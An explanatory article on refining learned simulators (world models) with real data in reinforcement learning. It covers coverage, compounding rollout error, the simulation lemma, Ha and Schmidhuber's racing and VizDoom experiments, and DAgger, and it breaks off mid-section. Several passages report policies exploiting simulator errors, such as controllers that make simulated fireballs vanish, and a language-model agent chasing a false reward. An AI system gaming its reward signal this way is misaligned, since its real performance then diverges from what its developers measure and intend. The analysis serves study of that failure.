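# Refining a learned simulator with new data from the real environment: coverage, convergence and failure

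## What is a learned simulator, and how does the refinement loop work?

A learned simulator, or world model, is a computer model that predicts what an environment will do next, given the current situation and an agent's action. Engineers fit the model, usually a neural network, to recordings of what happened when an earlier agent acted, rather than writing its rules by hand. The real environment is the system the simulator imitates, such as a robot's surroundings, a website or a video game. A video game counts as real in this sense even though it is software.

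A learned simulator can reduce the time and risk involved in training an agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, often over millions of attempts, and real attempts can be slow or dangerous. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) notes that a single action in machine-learning engineering, such as training a model, can take days, and that an agent practising on a live user account could tamper with someone's finances. This position paper, which offers more argument than experiment, proposes that agents act mostly in a learned simulator and only occasionally in reality, with the data from those real trials used to improve both the simulator and the agent.

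A simulator fitted once to a fixed set of recordings learns only from the situations an earlier agent reached. A better agent reaches different situations, where the simulator has little data to support its predictions. The usual remedy is the refinement loop: run the agent in the real environment, refit the simulator with the new recordings, retrain the agent in the refitted simulator, and repeat. Each pass through the loop is called a round.

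### The basic terms

At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything about the present that affects what happens next. In a driving game the state includes the car's position, speed and heading, and the track ahead. The agent often sees only part of the state, called an observation, such as the current screen image. It then chooses an action $a_t$ (steering, braking) using a rule called its policy $\pi$. The environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $T$ is the transition model. Each step also yields a reward $r_t$, a number that measures success. Control engineers more often use a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

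A good policy collects much reward over the long run. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight, by means of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and maximise the expected return

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

DreamerV3, an agent that learns games and control tasks inside a learned simulator, uses $\gamma = 0.997$ (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). A reward 16 steps away then keeps 95% of its weight, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 5%.

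A learned simulator replaces $T$ with an estimate $\hat T$ and, in most systems, also estimates the reward. A rollout is one run of a policy. The environment supplies each new state in a real rollout, whereas in an imagined rollout the simulator predicts the next state, the policy picks an action there, and the simulator predicts again from its own prediction. Averaging the discounted reward over many imagined rollouts gives $\hat J(\pi)$, the policy's return in the simulator. Training in the simulator pushes $\hat J$ up, but the agent's users care about $J$.

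How closely the two agree depends a good deal on coverage, the degree to which the training data contain the situations and actions that the policy will meet. Write $\mu(s,a)$ for how often the data contain a given pair of state and action, and $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ for how often the policy visits that pair, which is the policy's state-action distribution. The coverage ratio is the largest factor by which the second exceeds the first:

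$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

If $\varepsilon(s,a)$ is the size of the simulator's error at the state-action pair $(s,a)$, then $\sum d^{\pi}\varepsilon \le C \sum \mu\,\varepsilon$. The average error on the situations the policy meets can be as much as $C$ times the average error on the data. Suppose a hairpin bend takes up one in 100 of a skilled driver's time steps but only one in 10,000 of the recorded ones, because the car that made the recordings usually left the track before reaching it. Then $C$ is at least 100. If the recordings don't include the hairpin, $C$ is infinite and the inequality gives no bound on the error. A coverage gap is a region like this, which the policy visits or would benefit from visiting but the data barely contain.

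### A worked case: the racing car and the fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a system small enough to explain part by part. Its first task was CarRacing, a top-down driving game with a new random track in every run and a reward for covering as many track tiles as possible in little time. The researchers recorded every image and action from 10,000 runs by an agent that acted at random, then trained two networks on these recordings, one after the other.

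The first network, a variational autoencoder with about 4.3 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compresses images. It reduces a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels (12,288 numbers) to a code $z_t$ of 32 numbers, from which a decoder can redraw the image. Training penalises the difference between the original and the redrawn version. The second network, with about 422,000 parameters, predicts the next code from the current code, the action and a hidden state $h_t$, which is a running summary of what came before. It outputs a probability distribution, a mixture of five bell curves, because a single prediction would work badly when an event has more than one possible outcome.

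The third part, the controller, is the policy, a linear formula $a_t = W[z_t\; h_t] + b$ with 867 parameters. Ha and Schmidhuber kept it small so that an evolutionary search could tune it. In each generation, the search scores 64 variants of the controller on 16 rollouts each, then shifts towards the better ones.

In CarRacing, the predictive network only supplied useful inputs to the controller, which trained in the real game. The controller scored 906 on average over 100 tracks, where 900 counts as solving the task. Without the predictive network's hidden state, the same linear controller averaged 632. But the method did not reduce the amount of real experience needed. The search took 1,800 generations of 1,024 rollouts each to pass 900, or about 1.8 million runs of the real game.

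In the second task, the controller trained entirely on imagined rollouts. The task was a scenario of the shooting game VizDoom in which the agent has to dodge fireballs for as long as it can. Here the predictive network also forecast whether the agent would die at the next step, which made the simulator a complete game. In the real game, the trained controller survived 1,092 time steps on average, against a target of 750 and 210 for random play. The only training data from the real game were the 10,000 random rollouts. The success depended on extra randomness that the researchers put into the simulator, because without it the controllers learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

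### The four-step procedure

Random play was enough for these two tasks because even a clumsy agent soon meets most of what matters in them: a random player in the VizDoom scenario sees plenty of fireballs before one hits it. Ha and Schmidhuber did not expect this to hold in general. In a difficult environment, they argue, parts of the world become available only after the agent has learned to find its way to them. Minecraft is a good example. A player who presses keys at random will hardly ever craft an iron pickaxe, so recordings of random play contain almost nothing about what an iron pickaxe does. For such cases they set out an iterative procedure, which they adapted from earlier work by Schmidhuber:

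1. Give the simulator and the controller random initial parameters.
2. Run the controller in the real environment $N$ times, and store all actions and observations.
3. Train the simulator on the stored data, and train the controller to maximise expected reward inside the simulator.
4. If the agent cannot yet do the task, go back to step 2.

The simulator in this procedure has to predict more than the one in the experiments. It must also predict the reward, because the controller no longer gets it from the game, and the agent's own next action. The idea is that a large simulator can absorb a skill such as walking, so the small controller can learn how to use it.

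Ha and Schmidhuber proposed the loop but ran only one round of it, which they write "was enough to solve simple tasks". Their results are therefore evidence that a simulator fitted to random play can be used to train a working agent, but they don't show whether further rounds help. They also name two difficulties to expect. The controller needs a reason to seek out unfamiliar places, so they suggest rewarding it where the simulator predicts badly. A network of limited capacity may also lose what it learned from old data as it learns from new data, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

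Control engineers had already run this loop on real hardware. Since at least 1997, papers by Schneider, by Schaal, and by Atkeson and Santamaría had discussed model bias, the problem of treating a learned model as though it were exact. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) addressed this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and a variance for every input, with a larger variance where data are scarce. The algorithm starts with random control signals. It then fits the model to all data so far, improves the policy inside the model until the improvement stops, runs the new policy once on the real system, adds the recording to the data, and repeats until the task is learned. On a real cart with a freely swinging pendulum, which the controller had to swing up and balance, learning took a handful of trials and 17.5 seconds of real experience. A cart with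 a double pendulum took 20 to 30 trials, and a simulated unicycle took about 20. These systems have few variables (the cart and pendulum have four), and Gaussian processes scale poorly to camera images, which is one reason later work turned to neural networks.

### The choices every loop must make

In symbols, round $k$ of the loop consists of three operations:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \text{rollouts}(\pi_k), \qquad \hat T_{k+1} = \text{fit}(D_{k+1}), \qquad \pi_{k+1} \approx \arg\max_{\pi} \hat J_{k+1}(\pi).$$

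Each operation leaves decisions to the designer, and published systems differ in nearly all of them.

After its random start, PILCO uses on-policy data, which is collected by the policy currently in training. This data covers the situations the policy now reaches, including those where the simulator overestimated how well it would do. It does not show what would have happened under actions the policy no longer takes. Data can instead come from a random agent, a separate exploring policy or a person. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned entirely from human play, using 2,541 hours recorded by paid contractors.

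The amount of data collected per round determines the trade-off between real trials and computation. With one trial per round, as in PILCO, a policy trained on a mistaken simulator is never used for long, but every trial requires a new fit and a new policy search. Larger rounds require fewer fits and searches for the same amount of data, but if the policy has an obvious flaw, later rollouts in the round mostly record the same flaw again.

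Old data are usually worth keeping when refining a learned simulator. A record of what the environment did after a certain action in a certain state stays true whichever policy produced it, as long as the environment does not change. This is an advantage over methods that update the policy directly from real experience. Yang explains that when results arrive late, the policy has changed many times since it produced them, and the correction factor for the mismatch can grow exponentially with the number of updates in between. For example, a shift of 5% per update compounds to a factor of about 130 after 100 updates.

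Developers who keep data must still decide how often to train on each part of it. *Curious Replay*, one of the methods that *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) builds on, trains more often on recordings where the simulator's prediction error is high. Selection can also do harm. For Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues trained the policy to imitate only stretches of play in which a contractor completed a task, but they trained the simulator's dynamics on an even sample of all play. A simulator trained on too many successes would have generated over-optimistic futures.

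When new data arrive, the designer can fit the simulator from scratch or continue training the existing one. Fitting from scratch to all the data, as PILCO does, carries over no earlier mistakes and is practical for a small model. Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters, and its training runs used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU chips, so retraining a system of that size from scratch in every round would take a lot of compute. Continued training takes less, but the network may forget what it learned earlier if it sees only the newest data. A common precaution is to mix old recordings into every training batch.

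Methods differ most in how they train the policy inside the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber used evolutionary search, which needs only the total score of each rollout. Deisenroth and Rasmussen computed the exact gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the policy's parameters (305 for the cart and pendulum) and used it to reduce that cost. The length of the imagined rollouts matters under any method, because each prediction becomes the input to the next and errors can build up. Training can also restrict how far the policy moves. Dreamer 4's training objective penalises departures from the imitated human behaviour, which keeps the policy near situations in the recordings.

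Finally, the loop needs a stopping rule. PILCO's algorithm ends with "until task learned", which assumes a test in the real environment. There is no good substitute for that test, because a high $\hat J$ may reflect either a good policy or a bad simulator. Yang also regards the trained agent's real-world performance as the gold standard for judging a simulator, but concedes that it reveals little about why a particular simulator fails.

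### Large rounds and continuous interleaving

The loops described so far alternate between training the policy in a fixed simulator and collecting data with a fixed policy. Richard Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) describes an older design without separate phases, in which the agent acts, updates its model of the world and plans with that model in small increments during a single run. Sutton's earlier paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), calls this a single process that operates alternately on the world and on a learned model of it, and reports results on a navigation task in which the agent learned the layout while planning routes through it. In the version named Dyna-Q, the agent uses every real step both to adjust its estimate of how good the action was and to update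 the model. It then draws a few imagined steps from the model and learns from them in the same way. The agent never has to wait for planning before it acts, because it follows its current policy. Sutton assumed that the learned model would often be wrong.

In practice, alternating and interleaved loops differ in how much they optimise the policy between corrections to the simulator. An alternating loop trains the policy thoroughly against a fixed simulator, so the policy is likely to learn to exploit the simulator's errors. PILCO does this in every round, even though each round adds only one trial. An interleaved loop updates the policy a little, collects new real data, and then updates the simulator a little, so it may correct an error that the policy has begun to exploit before the policy comes to depend on it. However, alternation lets engineers inspect a finished policy before running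 it on a robot, and schedule the real trials for when someone is there to reset the scene.

DreamerV3 belongs to the interleaved kind. Its simulator, a critic and an actor (the policy) all train on stored experience while the actor goes on playing in the real environment and adding to the store, which holds up to five million steps. From each batch of recordings the simulator learns to compress observations into a compact code and to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. Imagined rollouts then start from states in the recordings and run for 16 steps. Since at $\gamma = 0.997$ most of the weight lies beyond those 16 steps, the critic estimates the remainder. Hafner and colleagues combine predicted rewards and the critic's values $v_t$ by working backwards from the last step,

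$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big), \qquad R_T = v_T,$$

where $c_t$ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between trusting the critic at once and trusting the simulator for longer. The actor learns to choose actions with high $R_t$, with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. The critic also trains, at lower weight, on rewards from the real recordings, so it does not depend on imagined ones alone.

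In place of the alternating loop's round size, DreamerV3 has an adjustable replay ratio, which sets how many training updates the agent performs for the real experience it collects. In tests by Hafner and colleagues, higher ratios reduced the real interaction needed to learn a task but required more computation. In Minecraft, all the DreamerV3 agents they trained from scratch, without human data, found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play at the game's 20 steps per second.

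*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) includes DreamerV3 as a baseline with 1,000 real episodes per environment. One version starts with an empty store and the other with a store pre-loaded with demonstrations. In Minesweeper, where the demonstrations were random play, pre-loading made little difference. This would be expected if demonstrations help by adding coverage, but the comparison is between a single run and the mean of three.

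Its successor, Dreamer 4, leaves the loop out. Training first fits the simulator to recorded human play, then teaches it to predict the players' actions and the rewards, and finally improves the policy on imagined rollouts that start from recorded moments. The agent doesn't interact with the real environment until the final test. Hafner and colleagues chose this setting because a half-trained policy is hard to run safely on a physical robot, and because someone must reset the scene and supply rewards in real time. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 test episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. Training in imagination improved on plain imitation most at the hardest milestones. These results aren't directly comparable with DreamerV3's, because Dreamer 4 works with raw mouse and keyboard input and played longer episodes, and because DreamerV3 was judged on finding one diamond during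 training, which is a weaker test than a success rate afterwards.

An updated edition of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes Dreamer 4's result to a more expressive simulator and to data large and diverse enough that the policy can train without any real experience. If that is right, the contractors' recordings provided in advance the coverage that a refinement loop builds up round by round, because the contractors already knew how to play and reached parts of the game that random play does not. Few environments come with thousands of hours of skilled, fully recorded behaviour, and even in Minecraft the simulator received no data on the situations that Dreamer 4's own mistakes led to.

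## Why can a simulator that fits its data mislead the agent trained in it?

A simulator can predict accurately on average over the recorded situations and still mislead the agent for three reasons. The new policy visits different states from the data-collecting policy, small errors accumulate over an imagined rollout, and optimisation favours behaviour that the simulator wrongly predicts will bring high reward. In practice these problems tend to occur together. *Rollback* (2026), a paper on robot learning, warns that imagined rollouts which start from situations the policy has chosen may move outside the simulator's training data, where prediction errors can build up or the optimisation can exploit them.

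### New policies reach new states

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the mismatch with a helicopter. Engineers fit a model to recordings of an expert flying a manoeuvre, all of which stay close to the intended path. A controller computed from that model eventually strays off the path into regions where the model has almost no data. The model's predictions there are poor, so the controller's corrections may take the helicopter further off course.

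A learned simulator shapes the policy, and the policy determines which states the system visits, so those states can differ from the ones in the simulator's training data. Ordinary machine learning seldom has this problem. An image classifier's labels, for example, don't affect which photographs it receives next. The usual check of measuring prediction error on held-back recordings doesn't reveal the mismatch, because the old policy produced those recordings too.

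More recordings of the same kind may not help either. Ross and Bagnell study the agnostic setting, where the chosen class of models may contain none that is exactly right. Fitting then trades accuracy in one place for accuracy in another, favouring the places with the most data. A car model that treats tyre grip as constant might fit thousands of gentle laps very well and be badly wrong about a skid. Even if the class contains a model that is good where the new policy goes, the fitting procedure will select a different one if its error on the recordings is slightly lower.

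### Errors accumulate over an imagined rollout

Suppose the simulator's prediction is never off by more than $\epsilon$ when it starts from the correct state. In a rollout it starts from its own last prediction, which is already a little wrong. If one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states by a factor of at most $L$ (the Lipschitz constant), the error $e_n$ after $n$ steps satisfies

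$$e_n \le \epsilon + L\,e_{n-1}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad e_n \le \epsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}.$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives essentially this growth rate and credits a 2018 analysis by Asadi and colleagues. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 50 steps, the limit is 11.6 for $L = 1.1$ and 0.5 for $L = 1$. For $L = 0.9$, it never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout. A one-step accuracy that is ample in one environment can therefore be useless in another. For example, small errors die out for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl but grow for a pencil balanced on its tip.

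Both patterns appear in *SmallWorlds* (2025), a benchmark that tests learned simulators on isolated tasks. One simulator, MoSim, had relatively low error over short rollouts, but its error grew exponentially as the rollouts lengthened. The errors of three others rose much less. The researchers suggest that these three gradually lose information during a rollout and fall back on the general dynamics they have learned, so a flat error curve may partly reflect vague predictions. In a task with a spinning object, the error eventually decreased, probably because the object came to rest.

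The damage comes from feeding the simulator's predictions back into it. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tests this directly by inserting a fabricated fact into the state of text-based simulators and tracking its effect. When each prediction became the input to the next, the simulator kept carrying the false fact forward. The effect faded in a version that reasoned its way to the later state without taking any predicted state as input. This version was also more accurate over long horizons, with the same underlying network, data and training recipe.

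Designers can limit the growth in other ways. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proposes a simulator that predicts the change in the state at each step and normalises the network's internal values. This limits how far each step can move the predicted state, so its distance from the starting state grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. The limit prevents absurd values, but predictions within it can still be wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several such remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem. Long rollouts are especially unreliable in tasks with a lot of physical contact, where the dynamics change abruptly. For example, a millimetre's difference in a gripper's position can determine whether it catches a cup or knocks it over.

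Shorter rollouts reduce the accumulated error, but they can also produce worse policies. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a paper on robot control, a baseline simulator began to deviate substantially after 50 steps. By step 100 its predictions were severely corrupted in all three examples from LIBERO Long, a set of long manipulation tasks. The comparison shows only one recording per task, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. With the paper's own, more stable simulator, however, longer imagined rollouts produced better policies within the range tested. The paper suggests this may be because longer rollouts more often reach the end of the task, where the agent receives its only reward.

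### Optimisation finds the profitable errors

Mismatch and accumulation would cause trouble even if the errors were random. Optimisation makes matters worse because it selects policies by their score in the simulator, and errors in a policy's favour raise that score. Suppose 100 policies are equally good in reality, and the simulator's scores are off by random amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected error for a policy picked at random is zero, but the top-scoring policy will look about 25 points better than it is, on average.

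*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes an example from a text adventure simulated by a language model. The agent, also a language model, tried to dance in a closet. The simulator replied "You can't dance here" but still awarded ten points. In its next output, the agent took the points as evidence that amusing actions are rewarded, and it tried singing. A single false reward had changed the agent's actions and therefore which part of the simulator it explored next.

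Model exploitation is the name for a policy scoring well in the simulator by using its errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the possibility precise. A simulator $\hat T$ is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that it ranks in the wrong order:

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the real return and $\hat J$ the return in the simulator. The main theorem concerns any set of policies that contains some policy together with all small variations of it. On such a set, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does or gives them all the same score.

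The proof looks at small changes to a policy. If a change raises the return in the simulator but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after it are a wrongly ranked pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two returns always rise and fall together, and the rankings agree. The same argument applies to nearly optimal policies, because that set also contains small variations. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and it counts a reversal of any size. It shows that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

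A learned simulator does not always mislead the agent. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers think the short prediction horizon is the likely reason, and that replanning at every step may help. Replanning starts each prediction from the latest real observation, which a policy does not have while it trains entirely on imagined rollouts. The researchers caution that their simulators for other tasks may be less accurate.

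### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds how far a policy's predicted total can differ from its real one. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration, and Ross and Bagnell derive a version that depends only on the states a policy visits. They work with costs, so $J(\pi)$ now stands for the expected total discounted cost, and lower is better. They assume that the costs of states and actions are known and only the transitions have to be learned.

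They measure the simulator's error at a state and action by the L1 distance, the sum of the differences between the real and predicted probabilities of each next state:

$$\lVert T-\hat T\rVert_1 = \sum_{s'} \big|\,T(s'\mid s,a)-\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big|.$$

If a car skids on a bend three times in ten and the simulator predicts one in ten, the distance is $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. The distance is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 when the two distributions have no next state in common.

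To derive the lemma, imagine running a policy in the real environment for $k$ steps and then switching to the simulator for the rest. With $k = 0$ the expected cost is the simulator's prediction $\hat J(\pi)$. As $k$ grows, it approaches the real cost $J(\pi)$. The total error is therefore the sum of the changes that result from moving the switch one step later each time. Each of these changes concerns a single transition, because everything before it is real in both cases and everything after it is simulated in both cases. Write $\hat V(s')$ for the simulated cost from state $s'$ onwards. Adding up the changes gives

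$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\hat V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T}\hat V(s')\Big].$$

The factor in front is the sum of the discounts $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$. The term $d^\pi$ is the policy's state-action distribution in the real environment, with later visits discounted in the same way as later costs.

It remains to limit the bracket. The simulated cost $\hat V$ lies between $c_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The simulator puts some probability on the wrong next states, and the amount is half the L1 distance. This can change the expected cost by at most that amount times the range of $\hat V$. The result is

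$$\big|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big| \le \frac{H}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\lVert T-\hat T\rVert_1, \qquad H = \frac{\gamma\,(c_{\max}-c_{\min})}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The error in a policy's predicted total cost is at most $H/2$ times the simulator's average L1 error on the states and actions that policy visits. $H$ has one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because an error can happen at any step, and another because its effects can last for the rest of the run. With costs from 0 to 1, $H$ is 90 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9,900 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

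When errors are large or runs are long, the lemma is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the standard proof, which lets the simulator misplace a fresh portion of probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They keep track of how much probability the real and simulated runs still share. If the L1 error is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the overlap. For known costs between 0 and 1 this gives

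$$\big|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)},$$

which can never exceed the largest possible total. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the two limits are close, 0.45 from the lemma and 0.43 from the tighter formula. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ they are 22.5 and 6.9. The improvement requires an error limit at every state, whereas the version of Ross and Bagnell needs only an average.

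*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tighter formula to derive a safe horizon, the longest planning horizon at which a simulator cannot reverse the ranking of two policies by more than a chosen margin. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of about 333 steps. At that horizon, with rewards between 0 and 1, ruling out reversals larger than a tenth of the maximum return would require an L1 error below about 0.0007 at every state and action. This limit covers the worst case, so a less accurate simulator may still rank policies correctly, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

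### The bound for a simulator trained once

The lemma compares one policy's cost in two worlds. Developers want to know something else: how good is the policy $\hat\pi$ that comes out of training, compared with some other policy $\pi'$, such as an expert's? Ross and Bagnell consider the simplest procedure, which is to collect data once from a distribution $\mu$, fit a simulator and compute a policy in it. They split the difference in real cost into three parts:

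$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi') = \big[J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\pi')\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi')-J(\pi')\big].$$

The middle bracket, which can be written $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$, is the learned policy's disadvantage inside the simulator. It is zero or negative if training found the best policy there. The simulation lemma limits the outer brackets by the simulator's error where each policy goes. The coverage ratio $C_\pi$, the largest value of $d^\pi/\mu$, then converts each of those into the error on the data, $\epsilon_{\text{data}}$. This gives their Theorem 3.1:

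$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{opt}} + \frac{C_{\hat\pi}+C_{\pi'}}{2}\,H\,\epsilon_{\text{data}}.$$

Developers have some control over $C_{\pi'}$. If they want to do as well as an expert, they can keep the ratio small by recording the expert. But they cannot know $C_{\hat\pi}$ in advance, because the learned policy doesn't exist until they have collected the data, fitted the simulator and trained in it. They can safely assume only the worst ratio of any policy that training might produce. Ross and Bagnell expect a ratio close to this worst case in practice, because the simulator may greatly underestimate the cost in states where data are scarce, and training then steers the policy towards those states.

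Sampling all states and actions equally often would protect against every policy at once. But the ratio can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs, and the developers must be able to put the system into any state, which is possible in some games but hardly possible with a helicopter.

A worked example shows how quickly the bound loses its force. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let costs run from 0 to 1, so that $H = 90$. The simulator looks accurate, with an average L1 error of 0.01 on the data. But the data put only 1% of their weight on a region where the learned policy spends half its time, which makes $C_{\hat\pi} = 50$. The comparison policy is well covered, with $C_{\pi'} = 2$. If training in the simulator succeeded, the learned policy can be worse than the comparison policy by at most

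$$\frac{50+2}{2}\times 90\times 0.01 = 23.4.$$

Total cost cannot exceed $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so the bound guarantees nothing. The average error on the data would have to be about 0.0004 to bring the bound down to 1.

A simulator can be bad despite a low average error. All of the error may sit in the neglected 1% of the data, where the L1 distance would then be 1, meaning that the simulator puts half the probability on the wrong next states. The learned policy spends half its time there, so the simulator's average error under that policy is 0.5, fifty times the figure the developers measured. Lobel and Parr's formula gives a slightly better result. If the error under each policy were spread evenly, at 0.5 and 0.02, the two limits would add up to about 7.7 out of a possible 10.

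Ross and Bagnell use an environment with three states to show that the bound is not merely loose. The agent starts on a road, where each step carries a small penalty. It can step onto a ledge, where staying carries no penalty, but each time it stays there is a small chance that it falls into a pit and receives a large penalty at every step forever. The policy that made the recordings nearly always went straight back from the ledge to the road. The learned simulator is correct except that it predicts no falls.

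Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, each step costs 0.05 on the road and 1 in the pit, one in ten attempts to stay on the ledge ends in a fall, and the recording policy stayed on the ledge once in 100 visits. The simulator's average error on the data is about 0.0006. The best policy in the simulator is to walk onto the ledge and stay, with a predicted total cost of 0.05. The real cost of that policy is about 4.3, while a policy that avoids staying on the ledge costs 0.5. As the recording policy stays on the ledge less often, the error on the data shrinks towards zero, the damage stays the same, and the bound approaches the exact size of the damage.

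More data from the same policy would not necessarily reveal the fault. If the developers allow only deterministic simulators, which predict a single next state, the one without falls is the best available, however much data they have. More data reduce the part of $\epsilon_{\text{data}}$ that comes from limited sampling, but not the part that comes from restricting the class of models, which the bound still multiplies by both ratios. Ross and Bagnell propose collecting data with the learned policies as well, which removes $C_{\hat\pi}$ from the guarantee.

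### Fireballs that never come

The VizDoom experiment of 2018 shows a policy exploiting such errors. In Ha and Schmidhuber's first attempts, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller sometimes moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Such tricks were easier to find because the controller received the predictive network's hidden state as an input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory.

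They added randomness to counter this through a setting called temperature, $\tau$. Each bell curve in the network's prediction has a weight, and the simulator picks one curve according to the weights and draws the next code from it. The temperature changes both the weights and the widths of the curves. The simulator raises each weight to the power $1/\tau$, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose one curve stands for "the monster fires", with a weight of 10%, and another for "it does not", with 90%. At $\tau = 1$ the weights stay the same. At $\tau = 0.1$ the chance of a shot falls to about one in 3.5 billion, and at $\tau = 1.15$ it rises to about 13%.

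Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 runs of the real game. Scores are average survival times in steps, followed by the standard deviation. Each run lasts at most 2,100 steps.

| Temperature | Score in the real game | Score in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 193 ± 58 | 2086 ± 140 |
| 0.50 | 196 ± 50 | 2060 ± 277 |
| 1.00 | 868 ± 511 | 1145 ± 690 |
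| 1.15 | 1092 ± 556 | 918 ± 546 |
| 1.30 | 753 ± 139 | 732 ± 269 |
| Random play | 210 ± 108 | n/a |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller achieved an almost perfect score in the simulator but did no better than random play in the game. The simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so nearly any policy would have scored well and dodging gave no advantage. The controllers that stopped monsters from firing by the way they moved are better evidence that optimisation favours policies that exploit a simulator's errors.

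At a temperature of 1.15 the order reversed, and the agent lasted longer in the game (1,092 steps) than in the simulator (918). The added randomness made fireballs less predictable and sometimes killed the agent without any visible cause. A trick that depends on one exact sequence of predictions seldom works with that much randomness, but dodging still does. The policy transferred even though the simulator could not keep track of the number of monsters.

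Randomness is only a partial remedy. Too much of it makes the simulated game too hard to learn from, and at a temperature of 1.30 the real score fell to 753, although results also varied less from run to run. Scores in the simulator fell as the temperature rose, so they couldn't be used to find the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 only by testing controllers in the real game. Changing the temperature also only redistributes probability among outcomes the network already represents. If the recordings contain no example of some danger, a higher temperature will spread the predictions more widely, but the simulator still won't learn what the danger looks like or which actions lead to it.

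## When does the loop provably lead to a good policy?

Ross and Bagnell proved that a version of the refinement loop finds a good policy under three conditions. Some simulator in the chosen class must fit the data the loop collects, the search for a policy inside the simulator must succeed, and part of the data must come from a source that covers a good policy. Their loop adapts a method from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. The reasoning is easier to follow in that setting.

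### DAgger and the idea of no regret

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) considers a learner that predicts an expert's action from the current situation. Suppose the learner errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations along the expert's path. One mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to go by and keeps making mistakes. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can therefore grow like $T^2\epsilon$ instead of $T\epsilon$. With one error in 1,000 and runs of 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes per run instead of 0.1.

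Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first round trains the learner on the expert's runs. In every later round the learner controls the system, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. The learner's total cost then exceeds the expert's by about $uT\epsilon_N$, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available policy on the pooled data and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. $u$ is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but if a single mistake is ruinous, it can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

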